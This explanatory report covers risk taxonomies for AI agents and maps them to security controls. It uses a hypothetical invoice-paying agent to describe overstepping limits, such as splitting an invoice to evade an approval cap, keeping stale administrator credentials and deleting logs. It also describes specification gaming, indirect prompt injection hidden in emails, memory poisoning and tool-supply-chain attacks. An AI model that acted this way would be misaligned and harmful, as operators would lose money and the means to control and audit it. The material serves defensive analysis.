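# Building a Shared Risk Taxonomy for AI Agents and Mapping It to Security Controls

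## AI agents, risks and security controls

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to sort customer requests, install software updates, write to vendors and pay bills. The access that agents need for this work also lets them send money to the wrong place or delete the wrong file. The people who deploy an agent therefore need a list of what can go wrong (a risk taxonomy) and a list of safeguards (controls). Many lists of both kinds exist, but different people wrote them for different purposes, so someone still has to work out which controls address which risks. That is harder when every organisation names the risks differently.

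### How an agent works

A chatbot takes a message and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the text. In an agent, the model's output goes to other software, which acts on it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes the usual build: at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. (NIST is the US standards institute, NSA the electronic intelligence agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US government documents have used for AI since autumn 2026.)

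Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, distinguish AI agents from older automation by how much an engineer can know in advance. Trading bots have moved money without supervision for years, but an engineer could list nearly all their permitted actions and likely failures at the design stage. An agent works out its intermediate steps while it runs, so nobody can complete such a list. This is one reason writers on agent risk use categories rather than inventories of bad actions.

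*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of independence, from a model that gives one answer to one request up to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. It rates the security risk as minimal at the lowest level and very high at the highest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that risk rises with independence, because a system's behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as it does more on its own.

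In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mid-sized company uses an AI agent to handle invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, stores their details (including bank accounts) in long-term memory, and pays invoices of up to $5,000 without human approval. An employee in the accounts department must approve larger invoices.

The agent works in a loop that starts with its goal of paying valid supplier invoices on time. The goal doesn't specify details such as what makes an invoice valid or whether validity matters more than paying on time. Such gaps can cause problems even when nobody means harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance it wrote in May 2026 with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent might switch off security updates because they force restarts. This is called specification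 gaming, where an agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

Next, the scaffolding gives the model the goal, the newest email and a description of the available tools, and the model proposes an action. Models make mistakes. If a chatbot misreads $1,500 as $4,500, a person may catch the wrong number on the screen, but if the invoice agent does the same, it pays the wrong amount. Tang and Saadé observe that an agent may carry out a flawed plan perfectly well, with real effects before anyone detects the error.

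The agent proposes an action as a tool call, which is a structured request such as "pay this sum to this account". The scaffolding runs it with the company's own credentials, so anyone who can steer the agent can do whatever the agent is permitted to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a case similar to the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alerts because the activity in the audit logs looks like a trusted agent's normal work. Security specialists call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which a party with little authority gets a party with more authority to act for it.

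The tool then returns a result, perhaps a payment confirmation or the text of another email, and the scaffolding adds it to what the model reads. An outsider, such as a supplier or someone posing as one, can therefore write text that reaches the model deciding where money goes.

The agent stores some of what it reads in memory. Short-term memory lasts for one task, while long-term memory carries over to later tasks and here holds the suppliers' bank details. A false entry in long-term memory can therefore do damage weeks after the email that caused it, in a task that looks routine. Memory can also become outdated or contain personal data that the company should have deleted.

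The model uses the result and its memory to choose the next step, and the loop repeats until the work is finished. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake carries into later steps. Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. Reading email is safe enough by itself, and so is paying a known supplier, but if an agent does both, a stranger could use an email to reach the company's bank account.

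### From threat to control

Suppose a thief posing as a real supplier writes to the invoice agent and asks the company to send future payments to a new account. Security staff would use six terms to describe the parts of this scenario.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could do damage | A thief sends an email in a supplier's name with new bank details |
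| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat can exploit | The agent can change stored bank details on the strength of an email alone |
| Risk | How likely a harm is, taken together with how bad it would be | The chance that supplier payments go to a thief, and the sum the company would lose |
| Incident | An event that breaches security or a security policy, or is about to | The agent replaces the supplier's account number with the thief's |
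| Harm | The loss that somebody suffers | The company loses $4,200 and the supplier goes unpaid |
| Control | A safeguard that prevents, detects or limits a harm, or helps recovery from it | An employee phones the supplier on a known number before any bank details change |

An incident does not always cause harm. If someone spots the new account number before the next payment run, the company has had an incident but lost nothing. The risk is larger than the $5,000 limit suggests, because the limit applies to each payment and not to the total. Once the stored account number is wrong, the company pays the thief for every later invoice from that supplier until somebody notices. The control addresses the vulnerability because the company cannot stop thieves from writing emails, but it can make sure that an email alone is not enough to change the account number.

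These definitions are simplified, and the official ones differ from each other. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* lists 22 definitions from different publications. Most differ by a few words, such as whether the possible victims include "the Nation", but some differ in substance. One defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is close to what the table calls risk. Another covers the potential for someone to exploit a vulnerability as well as the event itself. NIST does not choose between them, and it warns readers not to treat glossary entries as "official" or "preferred". Since even a basic term has this many definitions, disagreement over newer terms for agents is to be expected.

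### Attacks and unprompted errors

The thief's email could simply give a false account number, which might fool a human clerk as well. Or it could contain instructions for the model to skip the usual checks and update the account at once, perhaps hidden in white text on a white background. The second method is prompt injection, in which input makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the email as one run of text and cannot reliably identify which parts carry authority.

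Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types instructions to the model, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the greater worry for the invoice agent because it has to read emails from strangers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a similar example, in which a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

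An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a genuine invoice for $8,000 is due today and the employee who approves large payments is on holiday. The agent pays it as two invoices of $4,000, each small enough not to need approval. The supplier receives the right amount on time, but the agent has bypassed the company's spending limit.

NIST, NSA and CISA call a serious event of this second sort a "control incident": an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An action that results from prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, even though the person who directed it had no authority to do so. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents,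 in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident that may fall outside the cyber domain, and the split invoice fits that description.

The cause affects which safeguards help. A filter that screens incoming email for hidden instructions might stop the thief but would not prevent the split invoice, because that email was legitimate. A daily cap on payments to any one supplier would catch the split and also slow the thief down. Investigators may not know the cause at first, because a log of a payment to the wrong account looks much the same whether a criminal planted the number or the model garbled it.

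Not everyone draws the line where these three agencies do. In the May guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has wide access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The guidance classifies this case under "behaviour risks", which also covers specification gaming. Under the October definitions, the deletion would not be the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary instructed it. NSA and CISA helped write both documents, five months apart. Each scheme is reasonable for its purpose, but a company that counts its incidents under one cannot compare the total with a count under the other.

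### Taxonomies, catalogues and crosswalks

A risk taxonomy is a set of named, defined and ordered categories for things that can go wrong. "Indirect prompt injection" might be one category, under a broader heading for attacks on the model's input. The order helps readers find the right category, and the definitions should allow two people who see the same event to put it in the same one.

A control catalogue is the equivalent for safeguards. The best-known one is NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which sorts its controls into 20 families. Each family covers one topic and has a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control or AU for Audit and Accountability. NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox, and the comparison fits because users must still work out which controls they need. For the invoice agent, the limit on what it may pay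 fits under access control, and the record of what it paid fits under audit.

A crosswalk is a published table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. It might link a risk called "prompt injection" to several controls in a catalogue, or link two catalogues to each other. Crosswalks can save a lot of reading, but they often provide less information than users assume. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) define a concept crosswalk as one that records only that two entries are related. It does not show whether the first entry achieves the second, forms part of it or merely overlaps with it. They add that people use the words "mapping" and "crosswalk" widely and inconsistently, and that many people who create these tables never state their purpose, so readers have to guess.

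Several groups use these documents for different purposes. Developers need to know which weaknesses to design out before the invoice agent goes live. The security team has to choose controls, maintain them and justify the choice to whoever pays for them. An auditor starts with a list of expected risks or controls and asks for evidence on each. An insurer may want that evidence before setting a price to cover the agent's losses, and a regulator may want it after something has gone wrong. US law requires federal agencies to apply minimum controls from the catalogue, and NIST encourages state governments and private companies to consider using the same ones.

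Problems arise when these groups use different names for the same risk. Suppose the security team at the invoice agent's company has recorded a risk as "prompt injection through supplier email" and listed the phone call to the supplier as its control. The auditor's checklist instead uses "excessive agency", a term from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks. It means giving a model-based system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Both entries cover the same weakness, that an email alone can change a bank account. But because the team filed the phone call under its own name for the risk, the auditor's row for "excessive agency" stays empty even though the company has the safeguard.

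Using the same term for different risks is probably more dangerous than using different terms for the same risk. If the team uses "prompt injection" to mean only messages that users type, but the auditor also includes emails, the risk may be marked as covered while the agent remains exposed to malicious instructions in a supplier's emails.

Tang and Saadé report the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, held a workshop for industry and other groups, where participants said that risk assessments are hard to compare across sectors because there is no widely shared taxonomy of agents. The usual official advice does not solve this problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to model threats with up-to-date risk taxonomies, but they name two sources, so a team that uses both starts with two sets of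 names. The sources are OWASP's project on generative AI and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE.

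## What a risk taxonomy classifies and how to judge one

### Causes, events and harms

Strictly, a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, but entries in risk taxonomies rarely do this. Most name a cause, an event or a harm, and people call all three "risks". If the thief's email to the invoice agent contained hidden instructions and the agent obeyed them, a taxonomy could list the incident by its cause (the hidden instructions), the event (the agent obeying them) or the harm (the resulting fraud).

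| What the list classifies | Entries that fit the invoice fraud |
|---|---|
| Causes | Prompt injection; an agent that can change bank details on the strength of an email |
| Events | An unauthorised change to a supplier's record; a payment to the wrong account |
| Harms | A loss of $4,200; an unpaid supplier |

Engineers mostly need to know causes, because they can fix those, while an insurer cares more about losses. A list that mixes these kinds can count the same incident more than once. Suppose the company's risk register (its inventory of risks) has separate rows for prompt injection, unauthorised payments and financial loss. One fraudulent payment belongs in all three rows, so ten frauds produce thirty entries. The phone call to the supplier would also be listed as a control for three risks, although it interrupts a single chain of events.

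A list of harms alone can miss events the company would want to know about. It would have no entry for the split $8,000 invoice, because nobody lost money.

Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, proposes a rule to prevent double counting at financial firms. An incident may have several causes and several impacts, but whoever records it must choose exactly one primary event. In one of Politano's examples, a customer exploits weak identity checks to get a large refund from a customer service agent. The weak checks are the cause, external fraud is the event, and the lost money is the impact.

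The rule is sensible, but the event can be hard to choose. Politano separates "unauthorized execution", where adversarial input redirects the agent, from "autonomous policy violation", where the agent exceeds its limits without outside manipulation. These are meant to be types of event, but only the cause distinguishes them, so someone who doesn't know why the agent paid the wrong account can't classify the payment. Even when the cause is known, the invoice fraud fits two categories. It is unauthorized execution because hidden instructions redirected the agent, but it also resembles the refund case, which Politano classifies as external fraud. Politano gives decision rules for two other pairs of events, but not for this one.

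Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched a public incident database for cases where chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 matching entries for 2025, but estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Some entries described one person, and others summarised reports about many users. Counting entries and counting harms are both legitimate, but a chart that compares one count with the other is not meaningful.

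### One dimension or several

The simplest taxonomies sort risks by one feature, such as the type of attack. They are easy to learn, but when a problem moves through a system, a single label describes only one stage of it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of malicious text that enters through an external tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action.

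A taxonomy with several dimensions instead describes each item in several ways at once, as a library catalogue records a book's author, subject and date. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and described 32 families of threat along four dimensions:

- the affected surface, meaning the part of the system that the threat compromises, such as memory or tools
- the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and its environment
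- the security property it violates, such as confidentiality
- the architecture in which researchers have tested it, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents

Under this scheme, the invoice fraud affects the agent's reasoning, memory and tools. It enters from the environment and violates the integrity of the stored bank details and of the agent's authority to pay. The architecture is a single agent.

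The extra dimensions can separate threats that look alike. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments on groups of agents in which the threat crossed the same boundary, from one agent to another. One tested whether an attacker could redirect the agents' behaviour, and the other tested whether private data leaked. Classifying these threats by boundary alone would put them in the same category, though they need different defences.

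Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not record the order of events, which matters when choosing a control. If the false account number reaches memory before any payment, a check on changes to memory can prevent the whole series of bad payments, whereas a check at the payment stage has to catch every bad payment. The architecture labels also need careful reading, because they show where researchers have tested a threat, not everywhere it could occur. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 used single agents. The total of 32 also overstates the number of separate threats, since the theft of access tokens appears under two families.

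*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 50 papers along six dimensions. The scheme is especially relevant to choosing safeguards because one dimension, the "control locus", records where in the system a control operates. The seven possible places are the prompt, the planner, the tools, the runtime environment, the supply chain, the audit system and the organisation's governance.

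| Dimension | What it describes | The invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The kind of security failure | Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Lifecycle phase | The stage of building or running the system | Specification, because nobody ruled out changing bank details by email |
| Trust boundary | Where information or authority passes between parties | From outside content to the agent, and from memory to later sessions |
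| Capability surface | The resources the agent can affect | Stored memory, and network access to the payment service |
| Control locus | Where a safeguard operates | Governance for the phone call; tools for a block on unverified changes |
| Evidence type | What supports a claim about the problem | None, since the case is hypothetical |

Chen and colleagues show what this adds with a case of stolen credentials. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outsider, and nobody notices for days. A conventional taxonomy would call this indirect prompt injection, which suggests filtering inputs better. Chen and colleagues also identify three failures: nobody had limited which files the agent could read, nobody had checked the tool server before installing it, and the logs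 did not link the agent's access to the credentials with the message that sent them out. Each suggests a control that would still help if the filter failed.

More dimensions also mean more decisions for the person classifying. Chen and colleagues define six lifecycle phases, from specification to operations, but later count their papers under eight labels. Three of those labels (execution, input and memory) are not among the six phases, and specification is missing. A busy security team would probably apply a scheme less consistently than the people who designed it.

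### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, a database run by a group at MIT, covers AI in general, not only agents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. An earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, and people still cite both totals. Both totals count entries, so if two frameworks list privacy, the database counts it as two risks.

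The group had hoped to build one classification, but the source lists were of two kinds. Some described broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others named particular hazards, such as noisy training data. The group could not translate either kind into the other, so it built two taxonomies.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one value for each of these factors, with "other" for unclear or mixed cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by their effects into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. A risk can belong to more than one domain.

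The invoice fraud was intentional and happened after deployment. It is less obvious whether a human or an AI caused it, because a thief wrote the email but the agent made the payment. "Other" is probably right, since it includes risks that arise from interaction between people and AI. In the domain taxonomy, the fraud fits "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and arguably also "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The repository separates causes from effects better than a single list would, but not completely, because some subdomains, such as vulnerabilities and "governance failure", are causes.

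Even the subdomain numbers need checking. In the 2026 article, 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud. On the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 4.2 covers fraud and 4.3 covers cyberattacks and weapons. If a company writes only "4.3" in its risk register, an auditor could look for controls against the wrong risk.

### Six tests of a taxonomy

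Security researchers faced similar problems long before AI agents. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, wanted organisations to be able to combine and compare their incident records. They judged taxonomies by six characteristics:

- **Mutually exclusive:** the categories do not overlap, so an item that fits one fits no other.
- **Exhaustive:** together, the categories cover every possibility.
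- **Unambiguous:** the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where an item goes.
- **Repeatable:** classifying the same item again gives the same result, whoever does it.
- **Accepted:** the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them.
- **Useful:** the taxonomy gives insight into the field.

Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of these, because any taxonomy only approximates reality. Simple lists of terms did particularly badly. A typical list of the time included both viruses and logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), but a virus can contain a logic bomb. Real attackers also combine methods, so an attack may fit several categories even when the terms do not overlap. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their nine failure modes for agents are not mutually exclusive, since a compromised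 plug-in might enable a prompt injection that then gives the attacker more access.

Howard and Longstaff classified the steps of an incident instead of giving the whole incident one label. An attacker uses a means of attack to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target. This produces an unauthorised result, which serves the attacker's objective. In the invoice fraud, a professional criminal uses a deceptive email to exploit a design flaw and modify data. The result is corrupted information and the objective is financial gain. Because the steps have an order, a security team can look for the points where a control would stop the attack.

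Some options within a step still overlap, but a tie-breaking rule can make them exclusive in practice. Under Howard and Longstaff's rule, if an attacker uses a toolkit that contains several scripts, the classifier records only the toolkit.

However, the chain has a serious gap for AI agents. It begins with an attacker, and Howard and Longstaff define an attack as intentional, so the split invoice doesn't fit, even if the taxonomy was complete for the attacks they studied.

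Later taxonomies are also incomplete. On average, the frameworks in the MIT repository address 8 of its 24 subdomains, and the broadest addresses 20. Only 7% mention risks from interactions between AI agents. Vague wording also makes risks hard to classify. Slattery and colleagues could not place about one in seven entries in their causal taxonomy, in some cases because the original wording was as broad as "damage to political and economic institutions".

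A top-ten list, such as those OWASP publishes, cannot be exhaustive because it stops at ten. Its entries are also unlikely to be mutually exclusive. The invoice fraud, for example, fits under both prompt injection, which is how the thief steered the agent, and excessive agency, which is why the agent could comply. Two careful people could therefore classify the fraud differently, which makes the list a poor basis for counting incidents. These limits don't defeat the list's purpose, which is to direct attention to the most important problems.

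A fairer test of a top-ten list is whether it picks the right ten risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' rankings with a large collection of incidents and finds only weak agreement. The experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incident data they came twelfth and second. The experts may still be right, because incident records have their own biases. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events, and a quiet prompt injection may never reach the news.

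### Measuring agreement between raters

Repeatability is the easiest of the six tests to measure. Two people classify the same items separately, and someone compares the results. The share of items on which they agree can mislead, though, because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

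Suppose two reviewers sort 100 incidents involving the invoice agent into attacks and agent errors. Each labels 20 as attacks and 80 as errors, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "attack" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have chosen "error" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, which could account for most of the observed 80%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

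Several papers report kappa scores for classifying agent failures or AI incidents. *AgentRx* (2026), *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) and *Repair or Resample?* (2026) classify ways agents fail at tasks, while *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations respond to incidents.

| Source | What people classified | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRx* | The critical failure in each of 30 agent runs, with one label per failure | 3 | 0.89 |
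| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to AI incidents, in 32 subcategories | 2 | 0.76 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | The type of failure in reports from GitHub and in published papers | 2 | 0.65 (GitHub), 0.72 (papers) |
| *Repair or Resample?* | 536 failures of multi-agent systems, with several labels allowed | 3 | 0.57 |

(The figure for *AgentRx* is an average over pairs of raters, and the one for *Repair or Resample?* uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people.)

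On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", so most of these results are respectable. The highest comes from a scheme that requires one label at one critical step, and the lowest from a scheme that lets raters combine labels. This is consistent with exclusive categories being easier to apply. But the papers used different failures and raters, and 30 runs is a small sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

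An average agreement score can also hide a category that raters apply inconsistently. In *Repair or Resample?*, raters agreed least on whether an agent's progress had stalled or become repetitive, with a kappa of 0.37, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for that category. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, agreement began at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of detailed categories. A later check with a separately trained second rater gave 0.61 to 0.79 across all the labels. Clearer definitions and training probably explain some of the improvement, though the later check used a new rater and its own sample.

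Language models can do some of this labelling. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a model agreed with each of the two human raters (0.84 and 0.88) more closely than the raters agreed with each other. This makes models attractive for sorting thousands of incidents, but it doesn't show that people in different companies would read the categories the same way. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* treats agreement with a model only as supporting evidence, which seems right.

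These raters all labelled events that had already happened. A company filling in a risk register classifies events that haven't happened, usually with less detail, so its raters may well agree less. We have even less evidence of agreement for the broader taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders can use the MIT taxonomies consistently. Chen and colleagues had only one person classify their papers, so they could not calculate a kappa. They recommend that future work have a second person independently label a random 20% sample. A company could do the same with its own risk register before giving it to an auditor.

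## The OWASP risk lists for language models and agents

Few companies that deploy agents will write their own risk taxonomy, and many will borrow one from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's documents have no legal force, but according to Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

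Security staff, developers and researchers write the AI lists under OWASP's GenAI Security Project. OWASP (2026) reports that the project has more than 30,000 members, but this counts members on LinkedIn, and hundreds of people worked on the latest list. The project's sponsors include companies that sell protection for AI systems. Such companies have first-hand knowledge of the attacks, but they also benefit when customers worry about being attacked.

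OWASP publishes two top-ten lists of risks. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers large language models (LLMs) that serve as one component of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that take actions, use tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. A program that only reads the total off an invoice belongs under the first list. If it can also pay the invoice, both lists apply. Many real incidents don't fit clearly under one list, so OWASP advises reading both.

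### The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Only the first two entries kept their places from the 2025 edition.

| 2026 place | Entry | 2025 place | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised, such as a log |
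| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A model, dataset or add-on from outside contains a flaw or something malicious |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with data or a model, sometimes so that it misbehaves only on a trigger |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model |
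| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) | An outsider extracts instructions or other material that users should not see |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | An attacker exploits the similarity search that selects what the model reads |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

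Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, with support from both practitioners and incident records. Respan describes typical cases, such as an add-on that can send email when it only needs to read a mailbox. The invoice agent has the same problem if the account it uses to look up suppliers can also change their bank details.

Unbounded consumption climbed even further, from tenth to sixth. The entry used to focus on attackers flooding a service with requests. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now centres on cost, because an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. An agent can also run up such costs by accident. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, another security company, that one request can turn into hundreds of operations behind the scenes. A spending limit would help if the invoice agent kept retrying an attachment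 it could not open, which a limit on incoming emails would not prevent.

OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth to tenth even though it widened the category, for instance to include insecure code from AI coding assistants. The list ranks risks relative to one another, so a lower rank does not mean that the risk has shrunk. A company whose agent writes database commands should probably still give it a higher priority than its rank.

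OWASP renamed the system prompt leakage entry "hidden context exposure" and broadened it. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a model. The new entry also covers other material that users do not see, such as tool descriptions and internal policies. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, the security blogger rharang called the old entry a decent discussion under a confusing name, arguing that the real danger is that people believe system prompts are secure. If the invoice agent's hidden instructions include the $5,000 approval limit, a thief who extracts them knows to keep every false invoice below that amount. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context.

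The reshuffle also changed the numbering, so a risk register should record the year of the list along with the entry number. For example, "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

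The final ranking gives the community vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project's leaders reason that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data should not override the votes of hundreds of practitioners. The weights are a judgement, and a different split would have produced a different list.

The incident data carried a quarter of the weight, which was enough to affect the ranking. Misinformation finished seventh, though it came near the bottom of the vote, because it was near the top of the incident data. Invicti suggests that voters were thinking of chatbots, where a wrong answer misleads one reader, whereas in an agent it leads to a wrong action. The invoice agent that reads $1,500 as $4,500 is an example. No attacker is involved, which may be why security practitioners gave the risk little attention.

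### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by incident count alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, the low count reflects the money companies spend on protection.

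The count is also consistent with practitioners overrating the risk. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models, so it comes easily to mind when people vote. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that practitioners vote according to their worries, while the incident data records what has caused harm.

The defense effect alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet that risk ranks high in both the vote and the incident data. Wilson says attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should be getting past the models, and the protection must come from safeguards around the models.

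But a low count is weak evidence that practitioners are wrong, because it may depend on how people label incidents. If hidden instructions in an email make an agent leak a customer list, a database that allows one label per incident might record only the leak. If OWASP's classifiers worked this way, they would have undercounted prompt injections.

Incident databases also contain many entries that are not attacks. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset with 7,725 entries in June 2026, allows several labels per incident, which reduces the problem of choosing a single category. It also counts disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as incidents, and includes one entry for each test in the vulnerability scanner garak. Totals from such records partly reflect what researchers chose to study and publish.

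Finding out which explanation is right would require counting failed injections as well as successful ones, and comparing well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. For now, prompt injection's first-place ranking is based mostly on expert opinion. That opinion could still be sound, because incident counts measure frequency, not severity. The invoice agent reads strangers' emails and can spend money, so even a rare successful injection would be expensive.

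OWASP's main advice, which makes sense under either explanation, is for developers to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published the agentic list on 9 December 2025, despite the "2026" in its title, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name a real incident for six of the ten entries. OWASP's guide to AIVSS, its scoring system for agent risks, gives hypothetical attacks for the other four.

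**ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack**, means that an attacker changes the agent's objective. The launch post cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. OWASP also describes an attack that could easily happen to the invoice agent. An email contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information, send that information to the attacker and delete the original email. The main safeguard is to treat whatever the agent reads as information that cannot authorize actions, and to require human approval for any action outside the original task.

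**ASI02, Tool Misuse & Exploitation**, covers harmful use of a legitimate tool. The launch post's example is Amazon Q, a coding assistant. This risk doesn't require an attacker. OWASP also describes an agent that takes "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, which contains everything on the machine. The best protection is a narrower tool, such as a payment tool that lets the invoice agent pay only verified accounts instead of any account number.

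**ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse**, covers agents with access they should not have. In OWASP's example, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them in a later one, where nobody expects it to have that access. Credentials that expire at the end of each task would prevent this.

**ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities**, covers risks from components that third parties supply. Agents make this old problem harder because they can pick up new tools while they run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. The launch post cites an MCP exploit involving GitHub. An attacker might also register a fake storage service with a name similar to a real one, so that agents send their files to it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a list of approved tools and checking where each one came from.

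**ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution**, means the agent runs code that an attacker supplied or influenced. The launch post names AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. Agents that need to run code should do so in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The invoice agent doesn't need to run code, so the company can leave out the code-execution tool.

**ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning**, covers false or malicious information stored where the agent will use it again. The launch post's example is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker spends weeks feeding a marketing agent small preferences about which websites to trust, until the agent publishes an article full of malicious links. Each preference looks harmless alone, so filters may miss them. A better safeguard is to record the source of every stored item and verify the important ones,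 just as the phone call to the supplier verifies bank details.

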